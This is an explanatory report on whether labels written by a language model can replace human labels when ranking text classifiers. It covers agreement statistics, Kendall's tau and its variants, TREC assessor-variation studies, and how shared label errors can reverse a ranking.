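# Ranking classification models with labels written by a language model

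## What does it mean to rank classifiers with a model's labels?

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not spam, hateful or not hateful, or a dozen news topics. Developers usually have several classifiers to choose from for the same job, and they compare them on a test set, a collection of texts that were not used to train any of them. People read each text and choose its class. Their choice, usually the majority vote of several readers, is the human label. Each classifier then predicts a class for every text, and developers score it by how well its predictions match the human labels. Ranking the classifiers by score gives the human order.

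A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can also label the texts. Researchers give it the same text and instructions that human readers would have had, and record the class it returns. A model used this way is called an annotating model, and its answer is called the model label. Model labels replace human labels as the answer key, while the texts, predictions and scoring rule stay the same. Working out whether the classifiers still rank in the same order takes both arithmetic and experiments.

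### What the scores measure

Suppose a test set holds 100 comments, 20 of them hateful by the human labels, and a classifier flags 25 comments as hateful.

| | Human label: hateful | Human label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier predicts hateful | 15 | 10 |
| Classifier predicts not hateful | 5 | 70 |

Accuracy is the share of all comments on which prediction and label agree, here 85%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are labeled hateful (15 of 25, or 60%). Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flagged (15 of 20, or 75%). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.67. Many papers compute F1 once for each class and report the average as macro-F1, here 0.78. Specificity is the share of harmless comments that the classifier did not flag (70 of 80, or 87.5%). Balanced accuracy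 is the average of recall and specificity, here about 81%.

These scores can disagree about which classifier is better. On the same 100 comments, 20 of which are hateful, a useless classifier that never flags anything has an accuracy of 80%. One that catches all the hateful comments but also flags 25 harmless ones has an accuracy of 75%. Their balanced accuracies are 50% and 84%. The ranking from human labels therefore depends on the score used, and a fair comparison uses the same score with the model's labels.

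Replacing the labels moves comments between the columns of the table. The rows stay put, because the classifier's predictions have not changed.

### The case for model labels

The main attraction of using a model's labels is their price. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid $416 for crowd workers to label 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, about 8 cents a comment. GPT-5.2 labelled their whole pool of 25,974 comments for $28, about a tenth of a cent each. Using the model also spared people from reading thousands of xenophobic remarks.

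The quoted price of human annotation tends to be too low, because some of the work is unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares how well people and models can tell whether "they" means one person or several, crowd labels nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to pay every worker but kept only some workers' answers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Experts cost far more. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) estimate that the staff time to describe 72 annotation projects, on a form with 26 categories, cost about €6,300.

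The saving depends on the model. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the price of having three crowd workers label an example at £0.41. It estimates the cost per example at no more than a quarter of a cent for a self-hosted model, but at about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro using 10,000 tokens, which is only a small saving.

Human labels can also be reused to score new classifiers on the same test set without further labelling. Model labels are most useful where no human labels exist: a platform or language that nobody has covered, a new definition of the thing to detect and the new classifiers built for it, or this year's comments when the test set is three years old.

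### Matching people, getting the scores right, getting the order right

People can want three different things from model labels, and these are easy to confuse. They may want the labels to match the human labels item by item, to give each classifier the same score that human labels would, or only to put the classifiers in the right order. Matching every human label guarantees correct scores, and correct scores guarantee the correct order. The reverse is not true in either case, as an invented example with ten comments and three classifiers shows (1 means hateful, 0 means not).

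| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy by human labels | Accuracy by model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Model label | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Classifier A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Classifier B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% | 50% |
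| Classifier C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 30% |

Judged against the human labels, the annotating model gets comments 4, 5 and 6 wrong, so three labels in ten are incorrect. This makes all three measured accuracies too low, A's by 30 points, but the order is still A, B, C. Someone deciding whether A is good enough to deploy would be badly misled, while someone only picking the best of the three would choose correctly.

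The example was set up to work. B makes four mistakes and shares one of them (comment 4) with the annotating model. If it shared two of the four, its accuracy by the model labels would be 70% and it would rank above A.

Distorted scores also occur in real data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible themes. Llama 3.1 70B had an average F1 of 0.44 against the crowd's majority labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. The likely reason is that two language models can read a vague theme in the same way, and differently from the crowd. This can still happen with models newer than these two. Asking people to review the labels did not fix the problem. When crowd workers saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding, GPT-4's F1 against their majority vote rose from 0.47 to 0.79. A human label used to check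 a model therefore needs to be one that people chose without seeing a model's suggestion.

The order of a ranking depends on item-level agreement. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) tested the two separately, on research papers that people and models scored with a checklist. On checklist items where models and people mostly agreed, the models' total scores ranked the papers much as the human totals did. Adding the items with low agreement made the ranking less stable. The study ranked papers, not classifiers, but it is a reason not to assume that bad labels are harmless when only the order matters.

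### Annotating models and judges

An annotating model labels each text once, without seeing the classifiers' predictions, and the same label then serves for every classifier, including ones built later. A judge is a language model that reads the systems' outputs, for example to grade a chatbot's answer or pick the better of two. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws much the same distinction between "annotator-oriented" and "evaluator-oriented" uses. It surveys only the evaluators, on the ground that a judge's reliability directly affects conclusions about another system. An annotating model's reliability affects such conclusions just as directly once somebody ranks classifiers with its labels, so it needs checking too.

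Annotating models and judges go wrong in different ways, though. Known biases of judges include favoring the answer that comes first, longer answers, and answers that the judge model itself wrote. An annotating model doesn't see the classifiers' outputs, so it can't favor one in these ways. But its labels can give undeserved credit to a classifier that makes the same mistakes, and the obvious candidate is a classifier trained on those labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on GPT-5.2's labels but scored them against human ones, and they still regard people as essential for evaluation.

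*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) shows how much judges can vary. It had five judges compare the answers of nine systems in 4,000 head-to-head contests on which people had also voted. The rank correlations it reports imply that, of the 36 possible pairs of systems, two judges each put 2 in the opposite order to the human votes, two judges each reversed 6, and one reversed 15. Such results are informative about ranking in general, but they cannot replace tests of classifiers with model labels.

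In the setting described so far, people wrote the comments and a language model only labelled them. A model can also write the comments, for instance when a developer asks it for 500 hateful comments and 500 harmless ones. In that case the label comes before the text. The invented comments may be easier to classify or odder than what people post, so a ranking on such a test set could be wrong even if every label were right.

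### How closely current models match people

Raw agreement flatters annotators when one class is common, because two people who both answer "not hateful" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_a$ is the observed share of items on which two sets of labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each class. In the ten-comment example, $p_a$ is 0.7. The human labels are "hateful" for 4 of the 10 comments and the model labels for 5, so $p_e$ is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

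*Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) follows the usual reading of kappa, in which 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement and anything above 0.8 is "high". In that work, seven language models sorted 1,097 laboratory test descriptions by format, and every pair of models had a kappa above 0.9. Because these kappas compare the models only with one another, they don't show whether the models agree with people.

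Several of the studies below use Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two annotators. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

In the broadest recent comparison, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) redid the labelling for 14 political science studies. The three, all doctoral students, and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts per study from the same written instructions. In the seven studies where the students agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the students' average alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

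So recent models agree with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. This is a lower standard than it sounds, because the students had no training on the tasks and never discussed hard cases. The authors expect that a trained team would do better. Alpha can also be low when raw agreement is high. In four studies where fewer than 14% of texts belonged to the class of interest, the students agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

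The more useful finding for ranking is that model labels differ from human labels mostly on texts that are hard for everyone. In the studies with better human agreement, models matched a given student on about 89% of texts when the other two students agreed, and on about 66% when those two were split. Classifiers presumably make mistakes on many of these hard texts too, so shared mistakes like B's in the ten-comment example are more likely than they would be if errors were random.

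A model's labelling errors can also favour one class over another. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models label evaluative sentences in TED talks and compared their labels with a senior linguist's. For sentences that express emotion, the models' alpha with the linguist was 0.37 to 0.47, against 0.25 for linguistics students with a semester's practice. For sentences that judge somebody's conduct, it was 0.23 to 0.33, against 0.16 for the students. The models did better than the students but fell well short of the "senior researcher" level that the paper's discussion credits them with. They found 84–90% of the emotion sentences but only 16–22% of the conduct sentences, many of which they labelled as emotion. A classifier that made the same errors would score too high when judged against these models' labels.

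Other studies found a closer match between models and people. In *HUME* (2025), El Assadi, Chung and colleagues gave people and language models the same samples from existing benchmarks. On classification, GPT-5 matched the benchmarks' labels 78.9% of the time and people matched them 79.1% of the time. With 40 to 48 texts in each of seven tasks, that gap amounts to less than one text, and the samples are too small to show which matched better. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured an alpha of 0.606 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and labels that their annotators had settled by discussion, compared with 0.585 between individual annotators. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), the kappa was 0.794 between the best model and people, and 0.872 between people.

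Hate speech is harder to label, and the wording of the instructions makes a large difference. Hakimi and colleagues first asked GPT-5.2, a strong recent model, whether each comment was hostile to immigrants. Crowd workers confirmed 49% of the comments it flagged. The figure rose to 61% when the researchers split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrays them negatively. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, found that smaller models agreed much less with human labels, but still ranked hate speech classifiers in a similar order.

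## How is the match between two rankings measured?

Most studies that compare a ranking from model labels with one from human labels report Kendall's tau. It is calculated by counting pairs of classifiers and depends only on their order, not their scores. The invented example below has five classifiers and two annotating models, X and Y.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
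| Accuracy by human labels | 88% | 84% | 79% | 73% | 70% | A B C D E |
| Accuracy by X's labels | 80% | 82% | 75% | 70% | 66% | B A C D E |
| Accuracy by Y's labels | 83% | 80% | 75% | 66% | 68% | A B C E D |

Five classifiers make ten pairs. X's labels put A and B the wrong way round and leave the other nine pairs as they were. With N classifiers,

$$\tau = \frac{n_{\text{alike}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{N(N-1)/2} = \frac{9 - 1}{10} = 0.8$$

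A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means as many pairs agree as disagree. The share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2. This conversion helps when reading results, because a tau of 0.6 looks poor but means that 80% of pairs are in the same order.

Two classifiers sometimes get exactly the same score, particularly on a small test set. A variant called tau-b allows for this by shrinking the denominator:

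$$\tau_b = \frac{n_{\text{alike}} - n_{\text{opposite}}}{\sqrt{(n - t_1)(n - t_2)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of tied pairs in the two rankings. When there are no ties, tau-b equals tau. If A and B had equal accuracy on X's labels, nine pairs would be alike, none opposite and one tied, and tau-b would be 9 / √(10 × 9), or 0.95.

Some papers report Spearman's rho instead, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks. Without ties it is

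$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a classifier's two ranks. With X's labels, A and B each move one place, so the squared differences add up to 2 and rho is 0.9. Rho is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings, so a rho from one paper and a tau from another are not comparable. Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, had the model DeepSeek V3 label how relevant passages were to search queries, and ranked 36 search systems by those labels. Compared with the ranking from human labels, rho was 0.978 and tau 0.898. Rho also falls further when one system makes a long jump. If A dropped from first place to last and nothing else changed, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0.

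### Picking the winner

Y's labels reverse D and E, the two worst classifiers. That is also one pair in ten, so tau is again 0.8. But someone who deploys the top-ranked classifier gets A, the most accurate, if they use Y's labels, and B, which is 4 points less accurate, if they use X's.

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, proposed a variant, tau-AP, that gives more weight to errors near the top. It compares each classifier only with those ranked above it. For the classifier in place $i$ of the ranking under test, let $c_i$ be the number of classifiers above it that belong above it. Then

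$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\frac{c_i}{i-1} - 1$$

With X's labels, A is in second place and the only classifier above it should be below it, so the first term of the sum is 0. The other three terms are 1, so tau-AP is (2/4) × 3 − 1 = 0.5. With Y's labels, the first three terms are 1. The last is 3/4 because, of the four classifiers above D, only E should be below it. Tau-AP is therefore 0.875. When errors are spread evenly over the ranking, tau-AP equals tau on average, so a tau-AP well below tau suggests that the errors are concentrated near the top.

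Real rankings can be much worse at the top than their tau suggests. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation, research groups run their search systems on the same documents and queries, and assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judge which documents are relevant. Yilmaz and her co-authors re-ranked the systems from the eighth TREC using only the judgments on documents that some system had placed first. Tau between this ranking and the one based on all the judgments was 0.733. Among the ten worst systems it was 0.955, and among the ten best it was −0.378, which is closer to a reversal than to a match. The labels in this experiment were missing rather than wrong, but overall tau can be high despite errors at the top, whatever caused them.

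For someone choosing a classifier, the most direct measure is the score lost by trusting the model labels, often called regret. It is the highest human-label score among the classifiers minus the human-label score of the classifier that the model labels rank first. In the example, regret is 4 points with X's labels and 0 with Y's. If B's accuracy by human labels had been 87.5%, X's labels would have produced the same ranking error, but regret would have been half a point. Unlike tau, regret reflects how much a mistake matters. It does not measure whether the order below first place is right, so a researcher checking a whole leaderboard still needs a measure over pairs.

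Many of those pairs may have no reliable order even by human labels. Suppose models A and B disagree on 100 of 1,000 comments and A is right on 70 of them. A leads by 4 points with a standard error of about 1 point, so another sample of 1,000 comments would almost certainly put A first too. If the test set has only 100 comments and A is right on 7 of the 10 where the models disagree, the lead is still 4 points but the standard error is about 3. A second batch of 100 human-labelled comments could then put B first, so model labels that put B first may be no more wrong than that batch would be.

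A sensible remedy is to count only the pairs whose difference by human labels is statistically significant, and report what share of them the model labels order correctly. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* did something close to this for its nine chatbots. Human votes showed a significant difference for 23 of the 33 pairs it sampled, and the two best judges got 22 of the 23 right. Claude Opus 5.5 had a tau of only 0.67 with the human ranking, but it reached a significant verdict on 17 of the 23 pairs and was right on 15. Many of the reversals behind its low tau were therefore on pairs where the votes or the judge showed no clear preference. The six undecided pairs belong in the report too, because a judge that rarely reaches a significant verdict could be right whenever it does and still be of little use.

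### What else moves tau

Tau depends on how far apart the classifiers' accuracies are, as well as on the quality of the labels. Suppose that switching from human to model labels shifts each accuracy by up to 2 points in either direction. Classifiers with accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% keep their order, so tau is 1. Classifiers at 84%, 84.5%, 85%, 85.5% and 86% could end up in any order, including the reverse.

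This makes it easy to raise tau, even unintentionally, by adding weak classifiers. If the model labels order five strong classifiers no better than chance, with five pairs right and five wrong, tau is 0. Suppose five much weaker classifiers are added, and the labels rank them correctly among themselves and below the strong ones. There are now 45 pairs, still with five wrong, so tau rises to 35/45, or 0.78, although the labels are no better. A study that ranks old baselines together with current classifiers should therefore report tau separately for the leading group.

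Tau is also coarse when there are few systems. Reversing one pair lowers it by 2 divided by the number of pairs, which is 0.2 with five systems and 0.056 with nine. A random ranking is also more likely to score well. Five systems can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those have a tau of at least 0.8 with the human ranking, so a random ranking reaches 0.8 about 4% of the time. With three systems, a random ranking matches the human one exactly one time in six. Even with nine systems, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* could not determine from tau alone whether its judges' errors were systematic or random.

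### Putting an interval around tau

A tau computed on one test set should come with an interval, usually computed with the bootstrap. The researcher starts with a table in which each row holds one comment's human label, model label and prediction from every classifier. The researcher then draws rows at random, with replacement, until the new table is as long as the original, so some comments appear several times and others not at all. Scoring the classifiers on the new table, once with each set of labels, gives two new rankings and a new tau. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the taus form the interval. Each row has to stay whole because classifiers tend to fail on the same comments, and drawing separately for each classifier would lose that connection.

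The result estimates how much tau would vary with other comments of the same kind. The resampled tau values tend to be somewhat low, because resampling adds noise to scores that are already noisy, which makes close pairs flip more often. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* reports a median tau of 0.67 over five judges, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.72.

That interval came from resampling the contests while keeping the same nine chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the judges would rank nine other chatbots equally well. Estimating that requires resampling the systems. In the five-classifier example, a researcher would draw five classifiers with replacement, drop any pair made up of a classifier and its own copy, and compute tau on the remaining pairs. Resampling the comments at the same time accounts for uncertainty from both the choice of classifiers and the choice of comments. The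 result is crude with so few classifiers, because a draw of five contains only about 3.4 different ones on average. It also assumes that future classifiers will resemble those tested, which is doubtful if the next one is built in a new way. Leaving out one classifier at a time and seeing how much tau changes is simpler and often as informative.

### How high could tau be?

People also disagree with one another, so two sets of human labels can produce different rankings. If two such rankings typically match with a tau of 0.9, it is unreasonable to expect a tau of 1 from model labels.

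The classic measurement of how well two rankings match comes from search evaluation, where critics had objected that people's judgments of relevance vary too much to support any evaluation. Ellen Voorhees (2000) tested this objection at NIST in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, using 48 queries from the fourth TREC. The original assessor and two others independently judged the documents for each query, and 14 assessors took part in all, according to *Experiment 1*, a NIST slide on the design. Choosing one of the three assessors for each query gives a complete set of judgments, and there are 3<sup>48</sup> ways to do this. Voorhees ranked the search systems under many of these sets and compared the rankings.

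The assessors disagreed a great deal. When at least one of two assessors called a document relevant, both did only about 40% of the time. But the rankings barely changed. NIST's slide *Consistency* gives a mean tau of 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs kept their order. Results were similar with other queries, scoring measures and kinds of assessor. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) lists a lower tau for Voorhees's study, 0.890, but the conclusion is the same. Voorhees adds in her lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, that absolute scores do change with the assessor and that only the comparison between systems is meaningful. It became a working belief in the field that rankings hold even when assessors disagree, and this is a large part of why people expect model labels to rank systems well.

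How far the belief applies to classifiers depends on why the rankings stayed stable. NIST's *Why Is Relative Effectiveness Stable?* gives two reasons. Scores are averages over many queries, so individual quirks tend to cancel, and most queries have a core of documents that everybody finds relevant, which search systems rank above the marginal ones. Averaging helps with classifiers too, provided that the quirks don't all favour the same one. The core of agreed items helps much less, because measures of search quality give most weight to the top results, where the clear cases are, whereas accuracy counts a disputed comment as much as an obvious one. Good classifiers also tend to get the obvious comments right, so their ranking depends on the disputed ones.

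This belief has limits even in search. In *Evaluation by Highly Relevant Documents*, Voorhees (2001) found that assessors often disagreed about the single best page for a query, and that evaluation results based on their choices varied widely between assessors. With one page per query, there was less to average over and no core of documents that the assessors agreed on.

Yilmaz and colleagues credit this 2001 paper with a convention that many later studies adopted, which treats two rankings as equivalent in practice if their tau is at least 0.9. This threshold is reasonable for search evaluation because two sets of human judgments produce rankings with a tau of about 0.9. It has serious problems as a general threshold. With fewer than seven classifiers, only a perfect match passes, because one reversed pair lowers tau to 0.87 for six classifiers and 0.8 for five. With 50 classifiers, two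 rankings can differ by 61 reversed pairs and still pass.

A ranking can also pass the threshold and still put the wrong system first. *Problems with Kendall's tau* (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007) was an early criticism of the measure, and Yilmaz and her co-authors give an example from the seventh TREC. An earlier study had proposed judging only the documents found by a single search run in which people had helped with the searching. For one such run, the resulting ranking had a tau of 0.954 with the official one, well above the threshold, even though the system it ranked first was actually the 11th best. Its tau-AP was lower, at 0.864.

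Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer test collection, the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track, which has short passages, four grades of relevance and no written explanation of what each searcher wanted. For each of 43 queries, two new annotators from a group of eight academics judged passages. Agreement was poor, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) between 0.17 and 0.28 on the four grades. Even so, the rankings from the new judgments had a mean tau of 0.879 with the original ranking, and 0.897 when the researchers mixed old and new judgments.

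The averages don't show that rank changes differed by type of system. Older keyword-based systems mostly kept their ranks, while systems built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most and often fell. The researchers also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems, using the original judgments as the answer key. The best combination of annotators scored 0.81 on the main measure, and the leading systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. When systems match the answer key about as well as other people do, a difference between two systems may only reflect whose judgments the key contains. The same would apply to classifiers that agree with the human labels as often as another human annotator would.

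A tau of about 0.88 to 0.90 is thus a fair target for model labels on this collection, and Farzi and Dietz's results, for a different set of systems, show that models reach it. GPT-4o's labels gave a tau of 0.893. Labels from Llama 3 8B, a far smaller model, gave 0.894, even though their kappa with the human labels on the four grades was 0.11, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o's. A human-level tau therefore doesn't prove that the labels are as good as human ones. Poor labels don't always produce a high tau, however. FLAN-T5-large, the smallest model tested, had a kappa near zero on all three collections, and its tau was 0.87 on the 2023 collection but only 0.72 on the 2020 one.

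Researchers can estimate the ceiling for classifiers if the test set records each person's labels, as some hate speech data sets do. A majority vote evens out individual mistakes, so matching a majority is easier than matching one person. A fairer method leaves one person out, ranks the classifiers by that person's labels and by the majority of the others, and computes tau between the two rankings. It then computes tau between the language model's ranking and the same majority ranking. If the language model's tau is as high as the left-out person's, its labels are about as good as one more annotator's for ranking these classifiers.

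### When more than one label is defensible

All these measures treat the human ranking as fixed once people have voted. But a comment can be hateful on one reasonable reading of the instructions and harmless on another, and a single reader may see both. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement, in which people give different answers and each is sure of their own.

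The standard procedure makes annotators pick one label, which discards information about which other labels they would have accepted. Six of ten people might label a comment toxic and four not toxic because all ten were certain, or because all ten found either answer acceptable and chose more or less at random. Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of such votes can recover how many people would have accepted each label unless the instructions covered what to do when both apply. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or, failing that, asking people to mark every label they find reasonable.

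The researchers then examined how forced choices affect rankings, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models as judges. The judge that agreed best with people's forced choices was up to 31% worse at the eventual job than the judge their own method selected. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight judges, one task was to classify comments as toxic or not toxic, so the result is directly relevant to ranking classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh by agreement with the forced choices. When the researchers instead scored the judges on whether they would filter the same comments as people who could mark both labels, Mistral Small came first.

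Those last human answers were partly hypothetical, however, because the existing data sets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often a person who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best judge if that share is zero, and Mistral Small is the best if it is 30% or more. When the judges were asked in both ways, their own shares ranged from 4% to 44%, so 30% is plausible for people but not confirmed. The experiment shows that the winner can depend on something the usual human labels don't record, but it doesn't establish which judge was better.

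A majority vote has the same problem when it serves as the reference for classifiers. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 comments, 100 could defensibly take either label. Classifier A is right on 800 of the 900 clear comments and matches the majority on 40 of the unclear ones, so its accuracy is 84%. Classifier B is right on 790 clear comments and matches the majority on 60 unclear ones, so its accuracy is 85%. The majority labels rank B first, although A is more accurate on the comments that have a right answer. If an annotating model labels every clear comment correctly and chooses the opposite of the majority on every unclear one, its labels give A an accuracy of 86% and B 83%. Tau would count this pair as reversed, even though every label the model gave is defensible.

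The instructions should state how to resolve unclear cases, because the right choice depends on what the classifier is for. A platform for children may want to remove anything that could be read as toxic, while a news site may want to keep any comment that could be read as acceptable. Where forced-choice labels already exist, asking people to mark all acceptable labels on a small sample helps a lot. In experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, 100 items with both kinds of answer worked almost as well as complete data. Researchers can then compute the human ranking twice, resolving the unclear items one way and then the other. If two classifiers change places between the two versions, the human labels don't show which is better, so neither order counts as a ranking error when it comes from the model labels.

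## When does the order have to survive label errors?

We assume for now that the human labels are correct, so every language model label that differs from the human one is an error. Only some of these errors can reverse the order of two classifiers. With two classes, such as hateful and harmless, we can tell which ones by counting. The formulas and examples below are this report's own calculations unless an author is named.

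### Shared errors

A classifier's measured accuracy is the share of comments where its prediction matches the model label. With two classes, they match when both are right by the human label or both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer. Measured accuracy is therefore the share of comments that both get right plus the share that both get wrong. The comments that both get wrong are their shared errors.

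Write $e_c$ for the classifier's error rate, $e_m$ for the annotating model's error rate and $s$ for the share of comments that are shared errors. Both are right on $1 - e_c - e_m + s$ of the comments, since subtracting the two error rates removes the shared errors twice. Adding the shared errors gives

$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1 - e_c - e_m + 2s$$

For classifier B in the ten-comment example from the first section, the formula gives 1 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, as in the table there.

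The annotating model's error rate is the same for every classifier, so it cancels in a comparison between two of them:

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + 2\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Each gap is A's accuracy minus B's. Shared errors count double because a mislabelled comment lowers a classifier's measured number of correct answers by one if the classifier was right about it, and raises that number by one if the classifier was wrong.

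So whether the order survives depends on how many errors each classifier shares with the annotating model, not just on the error rate of the labels. Even if the labels are wrong on 30% of comments, the measured gap between two classifiers equals the true gap when both share equally many errors with that model. The order reverses only if the worse classifier shares more errors than the better one does, by more than half the true gap.

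The order of two classifiers must survive, wherever the label errors fall, if the label error rate is less than half the true gap between them. This is because a classifier cannot share more errors with the annotating model than that model makes. The condition is too strict to be of much use. Labels that are 98% accurate guarantee the order only when the gap is more than 4 points, and leading classifiers are often closer than that.

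With more than two classes, a classifier and an annotating model can both be wrong and still give different answers. A shared error therefore counts twice in the classifier's favor if the wrong answers match and once if they differ. For example, a sports story that one labels "politics" and the other "business" gives the classifier less undeserved credit than one that both label "politics".

### The comments on which two classifiers disagree

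If two classifiers make the same prediction on an item, they both match its label or both miss it, so only the items where they disagree affect which one is more accurate. With two classes, exactly one classifier matches the human label on each of these items, and exactly one matches the language model's label. The accuracy order therefore stays the same exactly when the classifier that matches the human labels on most of these items also matches the language model's labels on most of them.

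In the earlier example of 1,000 comments, A and B disagreed on 100, and A was right on 70 of those. The model labels on the other 900 could all be wrong without changing which classifier ranks first, although both scores would be badly off. Item-level agreement over the whole test set mostly reflects those 900 comments, so it is a poor guide to label quality on the 100 that determine the ranking.

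Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, give the exact condition. Let $b$ be the number of disagreement items on which the better classifier is right, and $w$ the number on which the worse one is. Let $q_b$ and $q_w$ be the shares of correct labels in those two groups. In this notation, the better classifier stays ahead when

$$(2q_b - 1)\,b > (2q_w - 1)\,w$$

In the example, $b$ is 70 and $w$ is 30. If 80% of the labels are correct in both groups, A matches 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 of the 100 labels and stays ahead. If instead the labels are 90% correct where B is right, they must be more than 67% correct where A is right for A to stay ahead. At 60%, A would match only 45 labels and fall behind B.

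Because $b$ is larger than $w$, the order must survive if the labels beat chance where the better classifier is right and are at least as accurate there as where the worse one is right. Dorner and Hardt consider this the normal case. A good classifier tends to fail on the hardest items, as do annotators, so the labels tend to be less reliable on the items it gets wrong. Their exceptions include a worse classifier that was trained on part of the test set and has learned its labelling errors. A classifier trained on the annotating model's labels could be another.

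### Independent errors at one rate

The easiest case has independent errors, meaning that among hateful comments, and again among harmless ones, the annotating model's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. Suppose also that the annotating model mislabels both classes at the same rate $e$. It then mislabels a share $e$ of the comments that the classifier gets wrong, so the shared errors are $e \times e_c$. Putting this into the formula for measured accuracy gives

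$$\text{measured accuracy} = e + (1 - 2e) \times \text{true accuracy}$$

Label error multiplies every gap in accuracy between classifiers by $1 - 2e$, as Dorner and Hardt also derive. If $e$ is below one half, this factor is positive, so the whole order stays the same for any number of classifiers. With 20% errors, classifiers that are truly 90% and 85% accurate have measured accuracies of 74% and 71%, so a 5-point gap becomes 3 points.

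This is what would happen on an unlimited test set. On a real one, sampling noise can more easily hide a smaller gap. The noise hardly changes, because it depends mainly on the number of disagreement items, which the labels don't affect. Since the standard error falls with the square root of the number of comments, making up for the smaller gap takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many comments.

| Label error rate | What a 5-point gap becomes | Comments needed, relative to perfect labels |
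|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 points | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 4 points | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 3 points | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 2 points | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 1 point | 25 times |

### Many noisy labels or a few clean ones

A budget for 3,000 noisy labels could buy one label for each of 3,000 comments, or three for each of 1,000 comments, with the majority taken as the final label, as benchmark builders commonly do. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, single labels on more comments are more likely to rank the better of two classifiers first, provided that the labels are more accurate than chance and their errors don't favour the worse classifier.

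A rough calculation suggests that labeling three times as many comments once each separates two models better than labeling each comment three times and taking the majority. If single labels are 80% accurate, a majority of three independent labels is 89.6% accurate, and the measured size of a 5-point gap rises from 3 points to just under 4, or by 32%. Spending the same money on three times as many comments divides the standard error by √3, which makes the gap 73% larger relative to that error. The majority vote helps most when single labels are barely better than chance, and even then it raises the measured gap by only 50%.

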